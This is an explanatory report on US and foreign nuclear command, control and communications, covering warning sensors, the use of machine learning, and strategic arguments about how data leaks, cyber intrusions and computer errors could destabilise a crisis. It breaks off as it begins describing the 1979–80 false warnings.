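# Data leaks, cyber-attacks and computer error in nuclear and crisis command

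## How nuclear warning and command work, and where computers enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack, decide whether to use its weapons and send the order to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them keep most of the workings secret. The United States publishes the most, through budget papers, congressional hearings and declassified files, so the open literature on NC3 is largely about the American system. That system grew piece by piece from the 1950s. It now has some 250 separate ground, space and airborne parts, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and sustaining and modernising it will cost about $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Cortino and Murphy (2026) note in *The United States’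 Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the system is commonly called a "patchwork".

Nuclear warning and command use computers at nearly every step. Computers detect missile launches in satellite data, display the results to officers and route messages to the forces. Military planners also want to use more machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from example data instead of having programmers write them. Nuclear command is therefore vulnerable to stolen data, break-ins and wrong answers, just as banks and hospitals are. But a wrong answer in nuclear command could start a nuclear war, and people would have only minutes to catch it.

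The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, gives NC3 five functions, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, sets out in a study of the American system:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterising it (how large, from where, against what);
- adaptive nuclear planning, which means fitting strike plans to the crisis at hand;
- conferences through which the President reaches a decision;
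- receiving and executing the President's orders;
- managing and directing the nuclear forces.

Officials sum up the standard for all five as "always/never". The weapons must always be usable when the President orders it, and no one must ever be able to use them by accident or without authority. These requirements can conflict. Extra radio channels and quick procedures help keep the weapons usable, but they also create more openings for intruders and mistakes. Any of the locks, codes and second signatures that guard against accidental or unauthorized use can delay a genuine order.

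### One warning, from the launch to the forces

If a missile is launched from a silo in Russia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines, which burn for the first few minutes of flight. The American satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which began deployment in 2011. They send their data to ground stations, where software separates the heat of a missile from reflected sunlight and other clutter and combines successive detections into a track. Operators, including the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, use the output.

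When the engines stop, the bright plume disappears and the missile coasts through space, so radars matter more. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, and two more in Massachusetts and California are used to detect missiles launched from submarines. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the satellite and radar reports with those from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Officers must then judge from these reports whether an attack on North America, or on American assets or allies, is under way.

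NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, makes that judgement. US Space Command manages the sensors, and US Strategic Command runs nuclear operations. Hays traces this separation of warning from execution to the Cold War, when it lowered the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

If the data look serious, duty officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the warning. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, and a final one oversees the transmission of orders. The conferences link the President, the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command. Each conference follows a script.

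The President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, prepared for an October 2025 hearing on his nomination to lead Strategic Command, calls this a core tenet of American strategy, and Correll endorses it. Advisers may object, but no one else has to consent. A military aide stays near the President with a briefcase of war plans and communication equipment, and the President proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. He can then choose a prepared strike option or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis.

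The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and sends it simultaneously by radio, hardened satellite and E-6B aircraft. The aircraft transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive the order without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes issued in advance, and two people must confirm it independently before they act. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that need a further code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but a land-based missile can't be disabled after launch.

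### Half an hour, or much less

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach the continental United States. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and, in some cases, only minutes for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. Warning time is shorter than flight time because sensors must first detect the missile.

To launch on warning, meaning after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land, the United States must fit detection, assessment, the conferences, the President's choice and the sending of the order into this interval. The option exists mainly because of the missiles in silos. An adversary knows where the silos are, and a missile still in one when a warhead arrives may be lost. Submarines at sea don't have this problem. They provide most of the country's second-strike capability, the ability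 to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

The US government deliberately leaves open how it would respond to a nuclear attack. Hays writes that operational plans contain elements of three options: launching on confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations, and "riding out" the whole attack before replying. Correll told the senators that he opposed any reduction in the alert level of the silo-based force, and he counts its responsiveness among its main strengths.

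The choice between launching on warning and waiting for the first detonations also determines which computers matter most. A President who launches on warning relies entirely on processed sensor data, because nothing has exploded yet. If he waits, he will have physical proof of an attack, but his ability to respond will depend on whether the communication links have survived.

### Two kinds of sensor

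Because warning depends so heavily on sensors, American practice requires two kinds. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two independent sources using different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar, should confirm a warning. Infrared sensors detect heat, while radar detects the echo of its own radio pulse from a solid object. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Orbiting debris does return an echo, but it has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect.

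If two kinds of sensor err independently, the chance that both give a false indication at once is the product of their separate chances. Suppose, for illustration, that each gave a false indication on one day in a thousand. Both would then do so by chance on one day in a million. If a single fault in the equipment behind the sensors also corrupted both reports on one day in a hundred thousand, joint false indications would be about eleven times as frequent, and nearly all of them would come from that fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several safeguards assumed to be independent. The sensors rely on different physics, but their data go to the same computers and screens. The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 began in this shared equipment, with a training tape and a failed chip, while the sensors were working.

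The second confirmation also takes time, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Radar coverage is also uneven. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays points out that this leaves the country more exposed to missiles from the south. China's 2021 tests of an orbital bombardment vehicle made an attack from that direction less theoretical. If one came, satellites might be the only source of warning for longer.

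New satellites also complicate the rule. SBIRS has nuclear certification, which means a formal process has established that it will perform exactly as intended even in a crisis. The Space Force is now adding large numbers of cheaper satellites in lower orbits, and some of the newer networks that may feed NC3 lack this certification. A report from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the President. Hays asks how much weight the less certain data should get, but has no settled answer.

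### What the computers do

Nuclear warning has used automation since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network processed radar data with some of the first large computers. The missile-warning radars that followed filtered clutter from their own returns because operators could not do so unaided, and the infrared satellites of the 1970s relied on automatic recognition of missile plumes. Around these automated functions, many parts of NC3 used analogue technology until recently, and the Pentagon is now replacing it with digital systems. On September 23, 2025, Space Operations Command accepted new data-processing software for the missile-warning satellites at Buckley, part of a ground system that will serve both SBIRS and its successors.

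Digital equipment is faster than analogue equipment, easier to upgrade and better at passing data between systems. But analogue circuits fail in fairly few ways, and a saboteur usually needs physical access to them. The same software library or faulty update can be on many digital systems at once, so a single flaw can cause several failures, known as common-cause failures. Cortino and Murphy add that the newer communications rely on internet-like networks and services that may not have been tested for every kind of wartime damage.

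Some automation only moves data, such as by routing an emergency message or linking a satellite to the ground. The output should match the input, so errors are in principle easy to detect, for example with checksums or repeated transmission.

Automation that interprets data is harder to check because there is no original to compare its output with. It turns a string of infrared readings into "missile" or "no missile", or a mass of reports into a ranked list of threats. Decision-support systems, which gather, rank or interpret information for a human who decides, belong in this category. The officer or the President still makes the choice, but their view of the situation depends partly on the categories the software uses.

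Automation that acts would launch or release a weapon without waiting for a person. There is no public evidence that the United States has given a computer this role with nuclear weapons, and it has promised as a matter of policy to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a consequential step. The promise covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decision. The policy bans automatic launch, but it is much less clear about which steps in processing sensor data count as "informing" the decision.

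### Leak, intrusion and error

A leak is a loss of confidentiality, in which data reaches someone who should not have it through theft, carelessness or inference. Leaks do the most harm in planning and force management, where the secrets include target plans, submarine patrols and the procedures for authenticating an order. They also matter at the sensors, since an adversary who learns what a warning system ignores knows how to hide from it. A leak can do harm without any computer malfunctioning. The only damage may be that one side now believes it could find and destroy the other's forces, and the side that lost the data may not know about the leak.

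An intrusion is unauthorised access to a system, whether to read, alter or block its data. An intruder who only reads data causes a leak. One who alters tracks in the ground processing could create a false warning (an indication of attack when none is under way) or erase a real one. At the communication links further along, the obvious danger is that an intruder could block or delay an order. A forged launch order is less likely, since it would also have to pass the codes, the two-person checks and the locks.

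A computational error is a wrong output that no attacker caused. It can come from faulty hardware, a software bug, bad data, or a model used outside the conditions it was designed for. Warning and assessment are the steps most exposed to such errors, because software must interpret data there under time pressure and in rare circumstances. No large nuclear attack has ever taken place, so engineers must train and test programs on simulations, exercises and other kinds of launches.

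A computer error and an intrusion can look identical from the command post. An officer who sees an implausible track on the screen has to consider whether it comes from a real missile, a faulty program or an enemy in the network, perhaps within a few minutes.

### Machine learning in the American system

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in his 2025 posture statement that the command would use artificial intelligence to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", under human authority. He also spoke of opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts this with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly. But Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into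 the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

A month later, some sixty specialists at a roundtable in Washington took it as given that AI was already in parts of NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The two accounts are compatible because "AI" can refer to very different kinds of software. Some writers include rule-based programs that identify a launch from fixed criteria, which have been in service for decades. A model trained on past data, whose internal rules nobody wrote and few people can read, poses different problems.

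The early-warning system already uses rule-based software to identify launches and trajectories, which human operators then validate. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a tool NORAD uses to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Previously, the data sat in separate systems and no one at NORAD could see all of it together. In military intelligence, a field closely related to NC3, the Pentagon's Project Maven has applied machine learning to surveillance data since 2017.

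The best-documented case of software that has been tested is a filter for SBIRS. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article by the Space Force's acquisition arm, reports that SBIRS operators were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which works out at five or six real events a month. These false alarms are candidate tracks on an operator's screen, far short of a warning to the President, but someone has to deal with them. The new software examines dozens of features of each track, including speed, motion and altitude, and sorts real from false as the data arrive. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and discarded no real event. At that rate, operators would still face about 240 false tracks for each real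 one.

If the trial had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, it contained only about 83 real events. Missing none of them is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6 percent. The result would support a stronger claim if the trial included more real events, but the article does not give the number. Past tracks also would not show how the filter handles a new missile or a deliberate imitation of clutter. Any misses matter because the filter removes tracks before they reach the screen, so an operator can't overrule the removal. The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gives 2025 as the start of operational use. Both report a schedule, which is weaker evidence than an announcement that crews are using the software.

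The Missile Defense Agency has run experiments of a similar kind, with algorithms that tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has asked industry for a "data fabric" to join the Space Force's ground systems. Operators now coordinate by hand between systems that can't exchange data directly. The unit wants one network across all thirteen Mission Deltas, the service's operational formations. One of these, Mission Delta 4, includes the missile-warning squadron at Buckley, so the network would probably carry warning data, even though its stated purpose is command of space operations in general. In February 2026 the unit also sought cheap commercial sensors that could track missiles and tell real warheads from decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub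 on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. That request concerns missile defence, but the sensors would collect the same sort of data that a warning system needs, and some American radars already serve both purposes.

Other proposals would put software closer to the President. Hays describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions during a crisis or point out options that advisers had missed, and software that would reroute communications around damage faster than people could. The Federation of American Scientists sorts the possible uses into eight categories: research and development, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, force management, and force direction. Participants in its roundtable saw comparatively little danger in research and possibly extreme danger in decision support. Force direction ranges from sturdier crisis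 communications to a fully automated launch authority, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a statement that AI is used in it.

One participant argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and second thoughts. Hays thinks it may be better to get clearer warning data sooner, which would leave more time for conferences among more people. Either could be right, depending on whether leaders use the minutes that software saves to deliberate or to act earlier.

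### The other nuclear states

Russia has its own warning satellites and radars, as well as Perimeter, a system with no close American equivalent. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if a strike destroyed the Soviet leadership. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the fullest popular account, draws on people who worked on the system. The leadership would first have to activate it in a crisis. If sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost, launch authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet authorities did not build it. The United States also once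 had rockets that broadcast launch codes, starting in the 1960s, so Perimeter is unusual mainly in using sensors and set conditions to release launch authority. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. There is no public information about its current software, including whether any of it uses machine learning.

China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later, which requires little early warning. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe new early-warning satellites and large radars, and preparations to launch part of the nuclear force on warning. If the reports are right, Chinese leaders will come to depend on rapid processing of sensor data much as American and Russian leaders do, but with far less operating experience. The evidence is mostly American intelligence, which outsiders can't check.

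Britain's plan for a loss of communications does not rely on computers. Each prime minister writes letters to the captains of the missile submarines, to be opened if every link with London is lost. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system over the country's nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether "automatic" means that a machine is involved. France reserves the decision to its president, India and Pakistan have councils under their prime ministers, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. None of these countries publishes error rates for its warning software or a record of intrusions. The United States holds hearings and publishes budget papers, but it classifies even the directives under which it certifies an NC3 system as fit for use.

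## Why a data or software failure could destabilise a crisis: the strategic arguments

As long as people decide whether to launch, a leak, an intrusion or a wrong computer output can start a war only through how they respond. Strategists usually discuss this in terms of crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A state that thinks it is about to lose its missiles or its command links has a reason to act early, even if that belief is mistaken.

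Five arguments connect computer failures to such decisions. Most come from writers at American institutions, and no nuclear war has ever tested them.

### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed "normal accident" theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that if a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads faster than people can understand and stop it. Perrow put military early warning among the systems that have both properties.

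The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using formerly classified archives in which he found a series of "close calls". A later conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives his argument in three premises. Organisations that manage nuclear weapons are so complex that extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures. They are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes others. Their members also have parochial interests, which limit how much they learn from accidents. Sagan concludes that nuclear safety has severe limits and that new nuclear states are likely to run even greater risks.

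High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had long safety records despite obvious dangers, and credited the organisations' habits. The blog essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the main ones, including leaders who put safety first, authority for the people closest to a danger, continuous training and learning from near misses. The list also includes redundancy, which the two theories disagree about. High-reliability theorists think that several independent channels make a system dependable, but Sagan thinks the channels are often less independent than they look.

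Sagan's close calls could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The paper treats safety as an engineering problem and faults both theories. Perrow's chart implies high accident rates for nuclear weapons and aircraft, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart but has long been a very dangerous industry. Air traffic control is a poor example of safety in a tightly coupled system, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

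That criticism weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it is less reassuring about nuclear warning, because designers can't lengthen the time between a missile's launch and its impact. A government can loosen the coupling only by relying less on the option of launching on warning, or by giving it up.

### An advantage that the intruder can't reveal

Sagan's argument needs no enemy. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, consider what happens if one nuclear state secretly breaks into another's NC3 before or during a crisis. Their reasoning runs as follows:

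1. Deterrence is most reliable when both sides agree about what a war would do to them.
2. Nuclear weapons make agreement easier, because a state can display its missiles without making them much less deadly.
3. An intrusion into NC3 is useful only while it stays secret, since a victim who finds it can usually repair the weakness.
4. The intruder therefore can't use its advantage to persuade the other side to back down.
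5. In a crisis both may stand firm, one because it knows of the advantage and the other because it does not.

In an invented example, a state loses 1 unit by backing down, 100 in a war, and nothing if it stands firm and the opponent yields. Standing firm is then worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent also stands firm is below 1 in 100. If one state secretly disables most of the other's ability to retaliate, and so expects to lose only 2 in a war, it will stand firm at any chance below 1 in 2. The victim still thinks both would lose 100 in a war, so it expects the intruder to yield and stands firm too. If the victim had known about the attack, it would probably have backed down.

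Gartzke and Lindsay also work out what happens if the victim detects an intrusion, or thinks it has:

| What the target finds | No intrusion has occurred | An intrusion has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| An intrusion it can't repair | The opponent can bluff, or the target may use its weapons for fear of losing them | The intruder can coerce, or the target may use its weapons for fear of losing them |
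| An intrusion it repairs | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Earlier writers worried mostly about intrusions that the target detects. Gartzke and Lindsay think undetected intrusions are worse, because a state that learns of its weakness may compromise.

Some evidence suggests that states have wanted such an advantage. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a NATO source, about an American Cold War programme called CANOPY WING. The programme included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to aircraft and submarines in computer-simulated voices.

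It is far from clear that a leader would trust a cyberattack to disable an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledges that remote access to NC3 is difficult to gain. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that an intruder could shut it down. He writes that nuclear states probably have several command systems and, given enough time, could find ways to send orders without electronics. According to Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button". The attacker also can't usually test it on the real target, which gives a cautious leader another reason not to stake a country on it.

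Gartzke and Lindsay concede much of this. They think cyberwar is generally over-hyped, expect well-defended rivals such as the United States and Russia to be wary of trying to break into each other's systems, and describe the added risk of nuclear war as slight. They see the most danger between unequal opponents, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side has the skill to break in and a strong motive, since it would want to limit the damage if deterrence failed. Their argument holds even if the intruder is wrong about what its code would do, as long as it is confident enough to refuse to back down.

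### Shared systems and mistaken intentions

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, satellites or networks between nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one affects the other. The United States uses some of its warning and communication satellites for both, and Russia and China probably do the same. All three are developing plans to attack such systems in a conventional war to weaken the enemy's conventional forces. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these operations "incidental attacks", because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect. But the victim has to guess the attack's purpose, and may mistake a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear strike.

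Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which an attack on a state's sensors and communication links could lead to escalation. A state that feared it was about to lose its nuclear forces might use them first. A state without that fear might still read the attack as a sign that a nuclear strike was coming, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". The third, the "damage-limitation window", applies to the United States, which plans to destroy as many enemy weapons as it can if a nuclear war begins. If it were losing the sensors and links it needed for this, it might worry that it would soon be unable to do so. Acton later added a preface clarifying that he does not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. He argues that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option even if it would almost certainly fail.

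Intrusions add to the confusion because the same access can often be used for either spying or sabotage. Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war over the Baltic states, and technicians find unfamiliar code in a ground station for the American infrared satellites. These satellites watch for an intercontinental attack, but they also alert troops to shorter-range missiles. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, a study of American warning rules, describes space sensors that supply data to both regional and global warning centres.

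Russia may have planted the code to learn which of its conventional missiles the Americans can see. Or it may have meant to blind the satellites, either to help those missiles get through or to prepare for a nuclear attack. The code could also have spread by accident from a purely conventional network, or belong to China or North Korea. Technicians could probably work out what it does, but perhaps not before the President needed an answer. Even if the code only copied data, the weakness that let it in might let in something more harmful. Meanwhile, officers would have to choose between disconnecting the station, which would reduce coverage, and relying on data that an enemy might have altered.

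Russian operators might break into an American early-warning system only to spy on conventional defences. But early-warning data also help to guide American missile defences, so if the President's advisers discovered the intrusion, they might conclude that Russia was weakening those missile defences before a nuclear strike. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems. The President could do much less, such as dispersing bombers or issuing a threat. Even so, Russian leaders, who already fear a disarming strike, would see American nuclear forces moving and might have no idea why.

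How alarming the code should be depends on what the Americans believe about ordinary spying. Suppose they initially see a 1 percent chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike, and would expect to find such code in 90 percent of cases where it was. If they would also expect it in 60 percent of conventional wars with no nuclear strike planned, finding it raises their estimate only to about 1.5 percent. If they would expect it in just 5 percent of such wars, their estimate rises to about 15 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an unwritten understanding that everybody spies on warning systems could be calming, and why a norm against such spying could make any breach more frightening.

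Kroenig and Massa (2021) make the fullest case against the theory in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma. A leader who fears losing his weapons can negotiate, surrender, retaliate conventionally, send submarines to sea or move mobile missiles into hiding. A nuclear attack is nearly always worse than any of these if the opponent can retaliate, because it invites the strike the leader fears. Often there would also be no time to launch one. If radar detects a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, the defender has six minutes to identify it, decide and launch.

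Kroenig and Massa also cite historical cases. Soviet fighters shot down nuclear-capable American bombers on reconnaissance flights in the early Cold War, and Moscow did not escalate. In 1991 the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India flew nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani targets in 1999 and 2019, and both conflicts remained conventional. They admit that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, and that none of the aircraft or missiles in their cases could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear state.

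Kroenig and Massa's argument is strongest against the idea that a leader would respond to lost sensors with an all-out nuclear attack. But Acton thinks a frightened state would be more likely to use a few weapons to terrify its opponent, or to take steps that make later nuclear use more likely, such as issuing threats or dispersing missiles. Kroenig and Massa list threats and dispersal among the sensible alternatives to nuclear use, so the two sides partly agree about what leaders would do but disagree about how dangerous it would be. Kroenig and Massa also accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly cause an accident.

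The historical cases also involve aircraft and missiles, whose payloads become clear when they arrive. Code in a ground station may remain there for weeks while its purpose stays unclear. Investigators would have more time than the six minutes in the bomber example, but suspicion would also have longer to influence other decisions.

Russian and Chinese specialists disagree among themselves about how dangerous intrusions are. Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues' *Entanglement* (2017), a Carnegie volume, was meant to widen a debate that had been almost entirely American. In it, three Russian authors judge that strategic command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack, though they worry more about radio links to warning satellites. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, has called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. The volume's Chinese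 authors report that analysts in China are acutely aware of possible weaknesses in their own system.

### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear state might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, thinks digital technology makes such a war more plausible. He argues that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start one, since it could feed false information into warning systems or the news. He also expects AI to make this deception cheaper, and argues that leaders overloaded with information fall back on quick, intuitive judgements. He concludes that an outsider could set off a chain of retaliation between two states that had not planned to fight.

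In 2016 a website published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The episode shows that a senior official can react to an invented story before anyone has checked it. But posting a tweet is a much smaller step than ordering a launch, and no catalytic nuclear war (one provoked by a third party) has ever occurred.

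The argument that a third party might deliberately provoke a nuclear war is weak on motive. Few governments would gain from a nuclear war between other countries, and Acton calls the Cold War fear that China would start one "clearly absurd". A terrorist group might want such a war, but Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack early-warning systems at present. To deceive an American warning crew, a group would have to make satellites and radars give matching false reports, or break into the computers that process both.

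In Acton's version of the argument, a war could start without anyone wanting one. Several states may be spying on the same nuclear network at once, and if the victim detects one of them during a crisis with another, it may blame the wrong country. Something similar happened in February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, then a White House official, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The mistake did not lead to war, but the case supports the premise that officials tend to suspect the enemy they already have in mind. Acton notes that doubts about who was responsible might also make a government more cautious.

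### Faster analysis and time to decide

Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that software that interprets warning data faster would give a president more time to think while a missile is in flight. He suggests that a president with faster and better information could choose more prudently between launching and riding out the attack.

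The pessimistic argument also depends on people treating the time they save as a reason to decide sooner, perhaps because they expect the enemy to move faster too. The extra minutes then disappear, and everyone has less time to notice an error.

A state might also skip a slower check because it trusts its software. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China's interest in merging data from different sensors, and its optimism that AI can recognise false alarms, could undermine dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two independent types of sensor. China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system, according to the same analysis.

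Prediction would give leaders even more time. Hersman, Younis and colleagues, in *On the Radar*, discuss technologies that might reveal an adversary's intention to start a conflict before warning satellites had anything to detect. Leaders could use the extra time for diplomacy. But if they took military action instead, they would be acting on a forecast that radar could not confirm, because no missile would be in flight yet.

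The optimists can reply that the missile's flight time sets the deadline for a decision, and nothing forces a president to decide earlier. Researchers could test whether staffs would hurry anyway by giving crisis teams the same simulated warnings with fast or slow analysis, then recording how long they deliberate and how often they act on false warnings.

### The case that the danger is small

A sceptic can accept that these chains of events are possible and still think them very unlikely. States constantly break into one another's networks, and war has not followed. Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, has argued that governments use cyber capabilities in public and face little blowback. Gartzke and Lindsay also find restraint in the best-known cases of physical sabotage, the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, where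 the attackers probed cautiously for years and limited the disruption.

Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, rejects Rovner's argument. The record of known cyber-operations is good evidence that an ordinary intrusion won't start a war, but weaker evidence about nuclear command, since most of those operations had other targets. If governments have stayed away from one another's nuclear networks because they fear escalation, that fear partly explains why escalation has been avoided so far.

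Sceptics can also point out that officers and leaders have good reason to distrust a lone warning. NORAD's staff caught the false warnings that a training tape and faulty components produced, and nobody launched. In peacetime, a sudden nuclear attack makes little political sense, so people look for a fault. They might look less hard during a conventional war in which an attack seemed likely. Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, cite Sagan's view that a false warning of a French invasion sparked the Seven Years' War. However, the threat of nuclear retaliation, which eighteenth-century leaders did not face, is a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

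Better sensors and software could reduce false warnings. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning, and that the rule against AI should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks the old kinds of false alarm are now much harder to produce, though he expects AI to bring new kinds of failure. The Space Force's trial of its satellite filter supports the case that software can reduce false warnings, but only for familiar kinds of false track.

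The pace of AI adoption also matters. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they reported that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work was continuing, including the use of AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

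In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp consider this a valuable first step, with much work still to do. Vaddi, whose government sought the statement, hesitates to call it an agreement, because the two sides only put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. If Scharre and Depp are right about the Pentagon's priorities, AI is for now more likely to affect a nuclear crisis through conventional intelligence and planning than through the nuclear command system. That reduces the risk of a direct error in nuclear warning, but entanglement would still let a conventional mistake spread.

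### What evidence could settle

The wargame study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* observes that researchers on cyber operations and nuclear weapons can't yet tell which routes to instability are more likely. Some of the premises behind these arguments can be tested. Engineers can count how often supposedly independent safeguards fail together, which bears on the dispute between Sagan and the high-reliability theorists. Analysts can check records of past intrusions to see how long it took to identify the intruder and how often the first guess was wrong. Researchers can give one team in a wargame a secret advantage and see whether it takes more risks, as Gartzke and Lindsay would predict.

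The last step in each argument, from a frightened or overconfident government to nuclear use, rests on reasoning, because players in a game know that nobody will die and historians have no case of a nuclear state whose command system came under serious attack in a major war. The secrecy argument is also hard to test because an undetected intrusion leaves no public record, so nobody outside the intruding government can count how many crises ended peacefully despite one. Kroenig and Massa want those who believe in entanglement to bear the burden of proof, but their own case for continuing to target an adversary's shared command systems also depends on predicting how leaders would behave in a kind of war that has never happened.

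## False missile warnings caused by computers and sensors

The most detailed public record of false missile warnings covers American operations from January 1979 to June 1980. In that period, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live displays at NORAD, and a faulty circuit filled screens at other command posts with nonexistent missiles. Two senators and Congress's auditors investigated, and historians have since obtained many of the memos that officials wrote within days of the events. These documents show, almost minute by minute, how officers responded to the false warnings.

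### Thousands of conferences

In 1980, four American command posts watched for attack: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. SAC ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The infrared satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor, including the northern radars that would track intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other posts.

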